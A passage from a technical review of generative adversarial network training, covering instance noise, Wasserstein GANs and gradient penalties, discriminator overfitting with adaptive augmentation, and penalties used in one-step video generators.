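With plenty of noise, both losses give a moderate gradient. As the noise shrinks, the minimax gradient vanishes and the non-saturating gradient grows without limit, as in the frozen-generator measurements. Large gradients under −log D can therefore arise even when the discriminator has no errors.

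In the general case, Arjovsky and Bottou showed that the gradient pulls each generated sample towards real images, especially nearby ones, and pushes it away from other generated samples. The pull and push cancel where the noisy densities of real and generated images are equal. The generator's update must also go through noisy samples. Training the discriminator on noisy images does not correct its mistakes exactly on the thin surface of generated images, because a noisy image almost never lands there. A generator updated through clean samples could exploit those mistakes and produce meaningless images that score well.

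They also showed that the clean distributions must be close in Wasserstein distance if the noise and the JSD between the noisy distributions are both small. This justifies reducing the noise gradually while the GAN reduces the JSD.

The amount of noise is hard to choose. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* points out that even a tiny σ gives full overlap in theory, but so little probability lies between the surfaces that the discriminator can still draw a sharp boundary there. With a large σ, the generator learns the noisy distribution instead of the intended one. The best value depends on the gap between the surfaces and on the discriminator's capacity. Reducing σ during training may not solve the problem, since *On Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Training with Noise* (2019) warns that the original instability may return as the noise goes to zero.

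*Diffusion-GAN* (2022) cites earlier work in which instance noise did not work well on high-dimensional inputs, and its authors knew of no study showing that it worked on realistic images. Their method uses many noise levels instead of one and gives the discriminator the level as an input. Heavily noised images can then provide a signal when the distributions are far apart, while lightly noised ones keep the detail.

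Some methods for speeding up diffusion models, which create images by removing noise over many steps, now compare images at matched noise levels. *NitroFusion2* (2026) trains a fast student generator this way. It mixes noise into both a reference image x and a student image before the discriminator compares them. Each becomes (1 − t) times the image plus t times random noise, with the same t for both. A survey, *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), still gives disjoint supports as a reason a discriminator can separate samples without providing a useful signal.

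Overlap may not be the only reason that noise helps. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* argues that the overlap argument does not explain what noise does to the training algorithm. In its one-parameter GAN, training circles the solution, but instance noise makes it spiral inwards. The score in that GAN has the same slope everywhere, so the noise can't be helping there by restoring a missing slope.

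### Networks trained for a limited number of steps

The frozen-generator experiment gives the discriminator thousands of updates against a fixed generator, whereas in ordinary training it gets one or a few before the generator changes. Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019), in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, compared the two situations. They trained a GAN on handwritten digits until its images were good, then froze the generator and trained only the discriminator, whose loss soon fell to nearly zero. When they instead continued training both networks from the same point, for the same number of iterations and at the same learning rate, the loss stayed stable.

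This confirms that the discriminator could become near-perfect, but did not do so in normal training. They argue that competition with the generator holds the discriminator back, and that GANs depend on this. The protection was temporary, since joint training would also diverge eventually. Thanh-Tung and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory, arguing that a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update, with equal learning rates, cannot keep the discriminator optimal, although their proof covers only the linear case.

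Franceschi and colleagues question whether a constant divergence means that the generator receives a zero gradient. For finite, disjoint sets of samples, the JSD stays at its maximum when a generated sample moves slightly, so its gradient is zero. But the generator's update follows the slope of the current discriminator, which need not be zero, as in the example of the parallel lines.

Franceschi and colleagues studied that slope in infinitely wide networks, whose training can be described exactly. They proved that after any finite training time the score is defined everywhere and has a slope almost everywhere. If the critic starts from a score of zero and is trained only to maximise the difference between its mean scores on the two sets, its score is the training time multiplied by a fixed function. Longer training therefore makes the slope steeper without changing its direction. In their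 small experiments, networks of ordinary width behaved much like infinitely wide ones.

*When and Why Adversarial Training Improves PINNs* (2026) applies the same theory to GANs that help train neural networks to solve differential equations. It finds that when the samples are separable, the scores that a classic GAN discriminator passes to its sigmoid may keep growing instead of settling at finite values. How far the minimax loss saturates then depends on when the discriminator's training stops. The theorem about optimal discriminators describes the limit of that training, and the number of discriminator updates per generator step determines how much that limit affects the generator.

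Limiting the discriminator's slope gives more direct control than stopping early. If the score may change by at most L per unit of distance, the discriminator cannot give very different scores to a real image and a generated one that lie close together. Pinto and Birmpa (2026), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling*, study how the optimal discriminator for a KL-based loss changes as L grows. Without the limit, disjoint samples can make the divergence infinite and leave no finite optimal score. Pinto and Birmpa suggest starting with a small L, while the generated images are far from the real ones, and raising it as the images get closer, but they have not shown that this makes training more efficient.

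## Wasserstein GANs and gradient penalties

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) proposed replacing the JSD with the Wasserstein distance as the measure of how far generated data are from real data. The Wasserstein distance keeps changing as two distributions that don't overlap move closer together. As part of this change, the paper introduced a limit on the critic's slope to GAN training. The method, called WGAN, became one of the most widely studied kinds of GAN, though researchers still dispute whether the distance is the reason it works.

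### The cost of moving probability mass

The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a pile of earth. Turning the generated pile into the real one means moving probability from place to place, and each move costs the amount moved times the distance it travels. A transport plan pairs generated samples y with real samples x so that every bit of probability on each side gets a partner. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

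W(p, q) = minimum over all plans of the mean of ‖x − y‖

Searching through all plans is impractical for images. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore used a second formula with the same value, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual:

W(p, q) = maximum over all critics f with slope at most 1 of (mean of f over real data − mean of f over generated samples)

"Slope at most 1" means that f(x) and f(y) never differ by more than ‖x − y‖, a property called 1-Lipschitz. The gap between such a critic's two means cannot exceed the transport cost of any plan, because f(x) − f(y) is at most ‖x − y‖ for each pair in the plan, and averaging this inequality over the pairs bounds the gap by the cost. The theorem adds that the largest possible gap equals the lowest transport cost.

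The earlier example of two parallel lines shows how W differs from the JSD. Let the real data lie evenly along a vertical segment at horizontal position 0, and the generated data along an identical segment at position θ. Sliding the generated segment horizontally onto the real one moves every point a distance of |θ|, so W is at most |θ|. If θ is positive, a critic whose score is the negative of a point's horizontal position has a slope of magnitude 1. Its mean score is 0 on the real segment and −θ on the generated one, so W is also at least θ.

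| Gap θ | JSD | KL, in either direction | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | infinite | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | infinite | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | infinite | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent on W therefore moves the generated line steadily towards the real one, which gradient descent on the JSD cannot do. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for an ordinary neural-network generator, W is continuous in the generator's weights and has a gradient almost everywhere, a guarantee that does not hold for the JSD.

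### A critic that can be trained to its optimum

The WGAN critic outputs a raw score with no sigmoid, and the generator's loss is minus the mean score of its samples. The slope of that loss with respect to the score is −1 everywhere, so the loss can't saturate. The generator's gradient can still vanish if the critic is flat around the generated samples, but in theory the optimal critic is not flat there. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed et al., 2017) proved that if the optimal transport plan pairs a generated sample with a real one at a different point, the optimal critic rises with a slope of exactly 1 along the straight line from the generated sample to the real one, wherever it is differentiable. The critic's gradient at the generated sample therefore points toward its real partner.

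For the two Gaussians in the earlier example, N(0, 1) and N(4, 1), the optimal WGAN critic is −x, whose slope has magnitude 1 everywhere. If the generated data is eight units away instead of four, the slope stays the same, while the minimax gradient becomes nearly zero.

Training a WGAN critic for longer gives a better estimate of the gradient of the Wasserstein distance. This gradient stays useful when the distributions don't overlap, unlike the gradient of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Arjovsky and colleagues concluded that one can, and should, train the critic to its optimum before each generator step, so they no longer had to balance the strength of the two networks.

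Arjovsky and colleagues also claimed that an optimal critic makes mode collapse impossible. In the earlier example of a generator that covers only one of two clusters, the optimal GAN score is flat inside that cluster. If the clusters lie along a line, the optimal WGAN critic rises towards the missing cluster with a slope of 1 throughout the covered one. Only half the samples need to move there, but the critic pulls all of them equally, so the critic has to change as they move. The claim is strong for a method that only approximates this critic, although they saw no mode collapse in their own experiments.

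### Clipping the weights

The theory needs a critic whose slope has a limit, and a neural network has no such limit by default. Arjovsky and colleagues imposed one by keeping every weight in the critic small. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw 64 real images and 64 generated ones, and update the critic to increase its mean score on the real images minus its mean score on the generated ones.
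2. Clip every critic weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01.
3. After five such critic updates, update the generator once to increase the mean score of a new batch.

Weight clipping limits the critic's slope to a constant K that depends on the clipping range and the network's design. The critic then estimates K times the Wasserstein distance. Since K is unknown, the losses of two differently built critics are not comparable, but K does not change the direction of the gradient.

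On photographs of bedrooms, the WGAN trained two generator designs that failed or partly collapsed under the standard GAN method. One was a convolutional network without batch normalisation, a common stabilising layer, and the other was a plain four-layer network. The critic's estimate of W fell as the pictures improved, whereas an equivalent estimate of the JSD from ordinary GANs often stayed near log 2 even while the pictures got better. However, WGAN training sometimes broke down with high learning rates or with Adam, a popular optimiser that carries momentum from one update to the next.

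Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to limit the critic's slope. With a wide clipping range, the weights can take a long time to reach their limits, which slows the critic's training. A narrow range can make gradients vanish in a deep network, a problem Wasserstein GANs were designed to prevent. In 12-layer networks on a small spiral-shaped dataset, Gulrajani and colleagues found that with clipping limits of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the gradient grew or shrank exponentially as it passed back through the layers. If each of 12 layers halves the gradient, for example, only 1/4,096 of it gets through.

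"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" found that weight clipping wastes the critic's capacity. Most weights moved to one end of the allowed range or the other. On several toy datasets, critics trained to their optimum with clipping learned only crude approximations of the right function and missed the finer structure of the data.

### A penalty for slopes other than 1

Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a term in the critic's loss, and the resulting method is WGAN-GP, where GP stands for gradient penalty:

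critic loss = mean score of generated samples − mean score of real data + λ × mean of (‖slope of the score at x̂‖ − 1)²

Each point x̂ lies at a random position on the straight line between a real image and a generated one. "Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" sets λ to 10 in all its experiments and takes the target slope of 1 from its theorem about the optimal critic. The penalty is two-sided, so it applies to slopes below 1 as well as above it. A completely flat critic incurs a penalty of 10, the same as a critic with a slope of 2 everywhere. The method therefore discourages flat critics directly, which a simple upper limit on the slope would not do.

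The penalty treats each image separately, so the critic can't use batch normalisation, which makes each image's score depend on the rest of the batch. The penalty also checks the critic's slope only at sampled points. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) points out that this leaves large parts of the space unexamined, however long training lasts.

To test reliability, Gulrajani and colleagues sampled 200 architectures with random depth, width, activation function and normalisation. They trained each on small ImageNet pictures, once with the standard GAN loss and once with WGAN-GP. They counted a run as a success if its Inception score, which is higher when images are recognisable and varied, exceeded a threshold.

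| Minimum score | Only the GAN succeeded | Only WGAN-GP succeeded | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 88 | 110 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 147 | 42 | 11 |
| 7 | 1 | 104 | 5 | 90 |

Each method used one fixed group of settings, so this is evidence of robustness, not of better images under the best settings. Gulrajani and colleagues say they chose the range of designs to show where their method works. On equivalent architectures, its image quality was only comparable to the standard GAN's. Its advantage was that it could train stronger designs, such as a very deep residual network, whose shortcut connections carry signals past groups of layers. One such network reached an Inception score of 7.86 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, then a record for models trained without labels.

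Gulrajani and colleagues also trained a small text generator without a policy gradient. For each of 32 character positions, the generator output a list of probabilities. These lists went straight into the critic without any characters being sampled, so gradients could flow back through the critic as they do with images. In real text, each character is definite, so its list contains only ones and zeros. A discriminator can reject anything else outright and leave the generator without a useful gradient, whereas the score from a critic with a bounded slope still has to rise gradually towards real text. The model learned some statistics of English but made frequent spelling errors. They could not get comparable text with the standard GAN loss, though they did not claim that it was impossible.

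### The Dirac-GAN and zero-centred penalties

The generator can fail to converge to a stable solution even when the critic never saturates. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin showed this with the Dirac-GAN, the one-parameter GAN from the earlier sections. The generator outputs θ, the critic's score is ψ times its input, and the solution is θ = ψ = 0.

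In the WGAN version, ψ must stay between −1 and 1. The best critic has ψ = −1 when θ is positive and ψ = 1 when θ is negative, so it has to jump from one extreme to the other whenever the generator crosses 0. A few gradient steps can't make that jump, because the critic's gradient is proportional to θ and is tiny near the crossing. With a learning rate h, and as long as ψ is within its limits, simultaneous updates give

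new θ = θ + hψ

new ψ = ψ − hθ

Squaring and adding the two lines gives

(new θ)² + (new ψ)² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²)

Every update therefore moves the pair further from the solution. Mescheder and colleagues proved that alternating updates generally fail to converge too, for any fixed number of critic updates per generator step and any fixed learning rate. A critic that was always optimal would avoid the problem, but practical WGANs use a small fixed number of critic updates per generator step, such as five.

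WGAN-GP does not converge here either. Once the generator matches the data, the ideal critic is flat, with ψ = 0. But the penalty has a target slope of 1, so it is lowest at ψ = 1 and ψ = −1 and pushes the critic away from the solution.

Mescheder and colleagues proposed two simpler penalties that aim for a slope of zero:

R1 = (γ/2) × mean of ‖slope of the score‖² over real data

R2 = (γ/2) × mean of ‖slope of the score‖² over generated samples

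In the Dirac-GAN, both equal γψ²/2. With the original GAN loss and very small steps, the parameters near the solution change at these rates:

rate of θ = ψ/2

rate of ψ = −θ/2 − γψ

The term −γψ acts like friction. With γ = 0.2, the pair spirals inwards instead of circling, and its distance from the solution shrinks at a rate of about 0.1 per unit of time. At γ = 1, the circling stops and the rate is about 0.5. A much stronger penalty slows convergence. With γ = 10, the critic reacts so weakly that the slowest part of the error shrinks at a rate of only 0.025.

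The same penalty also prevents saturation in this example. Suppose θ stays at 1 while the discriminator trains. Without a penalty, the discriminator can always lower its loss by making ψ more negative, so it has no optimum. At ψ = −10, the minimax gradient is already below 0.0005. With γ = 1, ψ settles at −0.40, which gives a gradient of 0.16 under the minimax loss and 0.24 under the non-saturating loss. The penalty pushes the critic toward flatness but preserves the gradient while the generator is wrong, because some slope still lowers the discriminator's loss.

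Images complicate training because they lie on thin surfaces in pixel space. Even if the generator reproduces the real data exactly, an ordinary GAN loss does not remove a discriminator slope perpendicular to the surface, and this slope pushes the generator off the surface. R1 penalizes the slope. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with R1 or R2 converges, even on thin surfaces, if it starts close enough to the solution and uses small enough steps. The proof assumes that the generator can match the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from the data.

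In two-dimensional tests, both penalties did slightly better than WGAN-GP or no penalty. On larger image tasks, including faces 1,024 pixels wide, generators trained without a penalty soon produced only a few kinds of image, while R1 kept training stable. But the theorem doesn't cover a generator that starts far from the data. Training with R1 alone also diverged in Huang and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 kinds of image.

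### The distance or the bounded slope

The original explanation for why Wasserstein GANs work well is the Wasserstein distance itself. Arjovsky and colleagues supported this with the distance's well-behaved gradient, more reliable training, and a loss that tracked image quality. But they warned that when the critic has limited capacity, it is hard to know how close the estimate is to the true distance. The rival explanation is that bounding the critic's slope helps any GAN, whichever distance its loss represents.

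Ordinary GANs benefit from the gradient penalty too. Fedus and colleagues added the WGAN-GP penalty to the non-saturating loss and got performance similar to WGAN-GP's while using one discriminator update per generator step instead of five. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) finds theoretically that the ordinary GAN loss can give uninformative gradients but behaves well once a penalty limits the discriminator's slope.

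These results are less damaging to the WGAN loss than they appear, because limiting the discriminator's slope also changes how the ordinary loss behaves. Qin, Mitra and Wonka explain in *How does Lipschitz Regularization Influence GAN Training?* (2018) that if scores can change only slowly between images, all scores fall within a narrow range. Over a narrow enough range, any smooth loss is nearly a straight line. They trained face generators with the non-saturating loss and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the discriminator can stretch its input.

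| Limit on each layer | Range of scores | Range of the loss's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −8.1 to 126.5 | −1.000 to 0.000 |
| 1 | −0.68 to about 2.1 | −0.664 to −0.110 |
| 0.5 | −0.18 to 0.13 | −0.545 to −0.468 |
| 0.25 | −0.006 to 0.006 | −0.502 to −0.498 |

At the tightest limit, the loss is almost exactly a constant minus half the score. The discriminator then maximises half the difference between the mean scores of real and generated images, which is the WGAN objective scaled by ½. A tightly constrained ordinary GAN is therefore nearly a WGAN, so we can't conclude from its success that the WGAN loss is irrelevant. At the usual limit of 1, though, the loss's slope still varies sixfold, so the loss is only loosely "nearly linear".

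Qin and colleagues separated the two effects by replacing a loss L(s) with L(αs)/α, which stretches or compresses the curve but preserves its slope at a score of 0. They kept the limit on the discriminator the same. When α was very large, which made the loss bend sharply within the range of scores, spectrally normalised GANs performed worse. When α was very small, every loss they tried worked over a wide range of slope limits, as only the WGAN loss had done before. Even a cosine worked as a loss when the range of scores was narrow enough. Besides a bounded slope, training therefore needs a loss that stays close to linear over the scores that occur.

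Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, compared critics' estimates with the true distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They computed the exact distance, 41.21, by solving for the optimal transport plan. They then trained WGAN-GP critics for 300,000 updates, far more than a critic gets between generator steps. After correction for the critics' slopes, the estimates were about a tenth of the exact distance. In a two-dimensional task with eight clusters, the true distance at the end of training was still 6.92 times the corrected estimate.

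That is strong evidence against reading the loss as a distance, but weaker evidence about the gradients. The correction divides by the steepest slope anywhere, so one steep spot can shrink the estimate even if the critic's gradients point the right way almost everywhere. A more direct test is to improve the estimate and see whether the images improve.

Estimating the Wasserstein distance more accurately can make generated images worse. Stanczuk and colleagues trained a face generator with the c-transform, another way of computing the critic's objective, which estimated the distance between batches very accurately. Its faces were blurry, while WGAN-GP's looked realistic even though WGAN-GP estimated the distance poorly. WGAN-GP's loss also failed to fall as its faces improved, contrary to the original WGAN paper's claim that the loss tracks image quality.

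One problem is that training compares small batches, not whole distributions. In high dimensions, two random batches are far apart even if they come from the same source. Stanczuk and colleagues found that a batch of real faces was further, on average, from other real batches than a batch of identical copies of the average face was. The batch of average faces had a distance of 47.91, and a batch of cluster centres, each a blurry blend of similar faces, had a distance of 39.44. A generator that produced perfect samples would therefore have a higher loss than one that produced a single blur. This happens because two random points from a high-dimensional Gaussian are typically √2 times as far from each other as either is from the centre, and pairing the points to minimise the total distance reduces that difference only a little.

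Larger batches don't solve this problem, because the error in the estimated distance shrinks only at a rate of roughly n^(−1/d) for n samples in d dimensions. At d = 20, a plausible intrinsic dimension for small photographs, halving the error requires about a million times as many samples. Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolated from a test on 20-dimensional Gaussians that an error of 0.1 would require more than 10²⁰ samples.

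Stanczuk and colleagues then tried to remove each obstacle to estimating the distance. A smoothed version, the Sinkhorn divergence, needs far fewer samples, but generators trained with it still made blurry faces, even when it was computed directly between batches without a learned critic. They attribute this to the distance comparing images pixel by pixel. A photograph can be further from one of the same person in different light than from an unrelated picture. An imperfectly trained convolutional critic can respond to shapes and textures instead, so they think WGANs succeed because the critic fails to estimate the distance.

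The experiments with accurate estimates separate the explanations best, because they use the Wasserstein distance without the usual critic. They rule out the explanation that WGANs make good images by accurately minimising the Wasserstein distance between batches. They don't test an accurate estimate of the distance between the full distributions, which would require more samples than anyone could collect. That distance is lowest when the generator is perfect. Strong smoothing reduces the sampling problem, but only by replacing the Wasserstein distance with a different one.

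The bounded slope and the nearly linear loss have better support, although neither guarantees a better generator. Stanczuk and colleagues cite a comparison of seven GAN losses on four datasets, with 100 random configurations for each loss. No loss was consistently best, and the non-saturating GAN came close to WGAN-GP with suitable settings.

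## Discriminators that overfit: StyleGAN2-ADA and one-step video generators

A gradient penalty limits how steeply a discriminator's score can change, but it can't make up for a shortage of real images. A discriminator trained on only a few thousand real images can memorise them. It then becomes more confident on its training data, while the generator gets a less useful gradient.

### How memorising differs from a vanishing gradient

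The optimal score, log p − log q, depends on the density p of all real images, but a training set is only a sample of them. A discriminator trained on 2,000 photographs of faces can lower its loss by learning what faces look like or by memorizing those photographs. If it memorizes them, it scores a new real photograph much like a generated one, so making a generated face more realistic hardly raises its score.

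The gradient need not shrink when the discriminator overfits. Under the non-saturating loss, the generator still gets full-strength updates, but they come from a score that no longer measures realism. This is the same kind of fault as reward hacking. Changing the generator's loss can't fix it, because every such loss depends on the same score.

Measuring when image quality turns down requires a number for quality. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the usual one, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes real and generated images through an image classifier, fits a Gaussian to the classifier's internal features for each set, and compares the two means m and covariances C:

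FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2))

Lower is better, and 0 means that the two Gaussians are identical.

In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2, a successor to StyleGAN, on subsets of a collection of 70,000 faces. Every run began the same way, with FID falling, but FID eventually started to rise, and it did so earlier in runs with fewer images. The discriminator's scores for real and generated images overlapped at first and then drifted apart, and FID began to rise at about the point where too little overlap remained.

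Scores for real and generated images could drift apart because the discriminator was memorising its training images or because it was getting better at finding flaws in generated ones. To tell which, Karras and colleagues tested it on real faces they had kept out of training. The discriminator became less accurate on these faces and scored them more like generated images, as it would if it were memorising. The gradients also became "very simplistic" as the discriminator came to depend on a handful of features, which the generator could reproduce in images that otherwise made no sense.

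When Karras and colleagues made the discriminator smaller, which might have limited memorisation, it still overfit and results generally got worse. They also tried WGAN-GP and spectral normalisation, but neither worked nearly as well as the method they developed.

### Augmentation that follows the discriminator's scores

Image classifiers usually avoid overfitting through augmentation, which means training on randomly shifted, rotated or recoloured copies of each image. If a GAN's real images are augmented, the generator learns to produce shifted and recoloured images too. Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), introduced by Karras and colleagues, instead transforms every image the discriminator receives, real or generated, including during the generator's updates.

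The StyleGAN2-ADA paper tested 18 image transformations and kept the 12 that change geometry or colour. Each is applied with probability p, so at p = 0.2 only about 7% of images remain untransformed. A high p worked best with 2,000 training faces, but with 140,000 (the full dataset plus mirror images), every type of augmentation made the results worse.

ADA therefore adjusts p during training, using a measure of overfitting. Karras and colleagues tried two:

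r_v = (mean training score − mean held-out score) / (mean training score − mean generated score)

r_t = mean of sign(score) over training images

The first measure is 0 if held-out real images score like training images, and 1 if they score like generated ones. It requires held-out images, which leaves fewer for training when data are already scarce. The second, r_t, uses only the training images. It is the average sign of their scores, +1 for positive and −1 for negative, so the target of r_t = 0.6 means that 80% of training images score above zero.

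The rule for p is simple:

1. Start at p = 0.
2. After every four batches of 64 images, compute r_t.
3. Raise p by a fixed amount if r_t is above 0.6, or lower it by the same amount if r_t is below, but never let p fall below 0.

The step size lets p rise from 0 to 1 over 500,000 images, or about 0.0005 per adjustment. Both measures prevented overfitting and gave better results than the best fixed p, which tended to be too strong early in training and too weak later. However, a high r_t doesn't show whether the discriminator has memorised its data or is sound but paired with a poor generator, because training images score high in both cases.

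| Dataset | Real images | FID without ADA | FID with ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from museum artworks | 1,336 | 57.26 | 18.22 |
| Breast tissue under a microscope | 1,944 | 97.72 | 15.71 |
| Dogs | 4,739 | 19.37 | 7.40 |
| Wild animals | 4,738 | 3.48 | 3.05 |
| Cats | 5,153 | 5.13 | 3.55 |

How much ADA helps depends on more than the number of images. The dog and wild-animal sets are almost the same size, but without ADA their FIDs differ more than fivefold. FID is biased when there are few real images, so Karras and colleagues also reported the kernel inception distance, which is not. On the museum faces, ADA lowered this distance from 35.66 to 2.41 (in thousandths). Starting from networks already trained on photographs of faces reduced it to 3.16 without ADA and 0.81 with it.

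### Why the augmentations do not leak

With ADA, the discriminator rarely receives an unaltered image, but the generator can still learn to make clean ones. Karras and colleagues proved that this is possible if the augmentation is invertible as an operation on whole distributions, because matching the augmented distributions then forces the original distributions to match. Individual images need not be recoverable. For example, blacking out 90% of the images destroys those images, but the other 10% still show what the originals were like.

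Rotation shows where this breaks down. Suppose that a fraction u of the generator's images are upright, and that with probability p each image gets a random turn of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The fraction that is upright afterwards is

(1 − p)u + p/4

Real photographs are all upright (u = 1), so if p is below 1, the generator can match them only by making all of its own images upright. At p = 1, a quarter of the augmented images are upright whatever u is, so the discriminator can't detect a wrong orientation. When p is close to 1, the difference is hard to learn. At p = 0.95, 29% of the augmented images are upright if the generator always makes upright images, and 25% are if it picks orientations at random. In the experiments, generated images stayed upright as long as p was below about 0.85, and Karras and colleagues took 0.8 as the practical limit. With only 2,000 faces, ADA raised p beyond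 this limit, and FID began to worsen once p passed about 0.5, so ADA still needs a minimum amount of data.

*Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (2020), which reached the same idea independently, shows why both networks' updates must use augmented images. Augmenting only the real images made the augmentations appear in the generated ones. Augmenting both real and generated images, but only for the discriminator's updates, also failed because the generator's unaugmented images completely fooled the discriminator, leaving the generator with no useful information. The generator's gradient therefore has to pass back through the augmentations, so they must be differentiable.

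An earlier method penalises the discriminator if an image's score changes when the image is augmented. Karras and colleagues found that this lets the augmentations leak into the generated images. A discriminator that ignores small shifts can't penalise shifted faces, so their generator learned to produce them.

### Balancing the two networks by hand

Older remedies change how fast the discriminator learns or how confident it becomes. The simplest is to change the number of discriminator steps per generator step. In his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow doubts that the two networks need balancing. A GAN works by estimating the ratio of two densities, and the estimate is correct only when the discriminator is optimal, so he considers it acceptable for the discriminator to overpower the generator. If the gradient vanishes, he recommends changing the loss instead of weakening the discriminator.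 He also says that extra discriminator steps do not usually bring a clear improvement.

The argument assumes that a better-trained discriminator estimates the true ratio more accurately. On a small dataset, further training can instead fit the ratio for those particular images. Extra discriminator steps would then worsen the overfitting, because the discriminator sees each real image more often between generator updates.

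Heusel and colleagues gave each network its own learning rate instead. If the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator can stay near its optimum for the current generator. They proved that training then converges to a local Nash equilibrium, a point where neither network can lower its own loss by changing slightly. The proof requires the generator's learning rate to become negligible relative to the discriminator's. It also requires smooth gradients, which rules out networks with the common ReLU activation.

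In practice, separate rates helped even when they did not follow that pattern. For WGAN-GP on bedroom photographs, the critic's rate was three times the generator's, and the critic took one step per generator step instead of the usual five. FID fell from 20.5 to 9.5 in about the same training time. For a DCGAN on faces, the best setting gave the generator a rate 50 times the discriminator's, and FID fell from 21.4 to 12.5. Heusel and colleagues explain that a learning rate does not directly measure how much one network disturbs the other. The rates therefore have to be found by trial for each task.

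One-sided label smoothing, which Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, changes the discriminator's target for real images from 1 to a value such as 0.9. The optimal discriminator becomes

D*(x) = 0.9 p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Where there are only real images, the optimal score is log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, instead of infinity. Smoothing thus discourages extreme scores on real images, but it barely changes the scores of images the discriminator confidently rejects. For the two Gaussians four units apart, the optimal score at the centre of the generated data moves from −8 to −8.1 and its slope stays at about −4, so the minimax gradient is still tiny. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) reports that the paper that proposed instance noise similarly objected that smoothing does not fundamentally solve the vanishing gradient.

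Smoothing the target for generated images from 0 to 0.1 would make the optimal D equal 0.1 wherever there are no real images, so bad samples there would have no gradient to follow. Salimans and colleagues therefore smooth only the real labels.

*Deceive D* (2021) counters memorising by deliberately mislabelling some generated images as real, at a rate that adapts to the measured overfitting. If they make up a fraction α of the "real" images, the optimal score is

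s*(x) = log(α + (1 − α) p(x)/q(x))

This score can't fall below log α, which limits the discriminator's confidence, and it is still zero everywhere only when q = p. But it is flat wherever there are no real images, as it is when the generated labels are smoothed. Even so, the method improved StyleGAN2 on limited data.

### A discriminator with 8 billion parameters

Video generators are now often trained with a discriminator built from a large pretrained model, which may be strong from the start. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) turns a diffusion model that makes a video in 25 steps into a one-step generator. The generator and discriminator are both transformers with 8 billion parameters. The generator first learns to approximate the diffusion model's output in a single step, which gives blurry results. The discriminator starts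 from the original diffusion weights, with added blocks at layers 16, 26 and 36 that read its internal features and combine them into one score. Both networks then train against real data with the non-saturating loss.

Weakening this discriminator did not help. Freezing its pretrained layers caused artefacts, lowering their learning rate slowed convergence, and using fewer layers gave worse images. Lin and colleagues relied on an R1 penalty instead. An exact R1 penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which the software for training very large transformers did not support. They approximated it by adding a little noise to each real sample x:

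penalty = λ × mean of (score(x) − score(x + noise))²

For small noise, the score changes by about its slope times the noise. The average squared change is therefore the noise variance times the squared slope, which R1 penalises. λ was 100, and the noise variance was 0.01 for images and 0.1 for video.

The penalty kept the discriminator's loss above zero and training stable. Without it, the loss quickly fell to zero and the generator produced only coloured plates.

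The loss curve alone does not identify the fault. Loss saturation is unlikely under the non-saturating loss. Memorising also seems unlikely, since the collapse was rapid and the whole image run lasted only 350 generator updates. Easy separation is not enough to explain the collapse, because Lin and colleagues report that their discriminator could always tell real from generated samples before convergence, even though the training worked. Large, erratic slopes are a better explanation, as the penalty acts on them directly.

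Stable training depended on batch size as well as the penalty. With batches of 256 videos, the generator collapsed to similar outputs for different prompts, but batches of 1,024 avoided this. The final model makes two-second videos at 1280 × 720 pixels. On VBench, an automatic video benchmark, it scored 82.00, against 82.15 for the 25-step model and 67.05 for the blurry one-step model it started from. Human raters preferred its visual detail to the 25-step model's by a net 10.4% of comparisons, but preferred the 25-step model's structure by a net 38.5%.

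### Later one-step and video models

Several successors kept the approximate penalty. *SeedVR2* (2025), which restores degraded video in one step, applies it to real and generated samples with a weight of 1,000 each. The model trained for thousands of iterations without mode collapse. *Phased One-Step Adversarial Equilibrium for Video Diffusion Models* (2025) tries to reduce the resources a second huge network needs. It uses the generator as the body of the discriminator and adds small scoring heads, so that the two networks improve together.

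A penalty may not be enough when training starts from scratch. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ImageNet with three strengths of penalty, and FID stayed above 170 each time. They argue that a GAN loss allows many mappings from noise to images, so the generator keeps drifting between them. Adding a loss that kept each output close to its input noise reduced FID to about 54 in the same short test. They also used ADA-style augmentation in their full runs, but it lowered FID only from 3.98 to 3.86. The earlier results would lead us to expect a small gain, because the dataset has more than a million images.

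*Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* removes the gradient penalty altogether. Its generator outputs a velocity v, the direction and speed at which a partly noisy image x should change. The critic scores that velocity by how fast D would change along it:

score(v) = (slope of D at x) · v + rate of change of D with time

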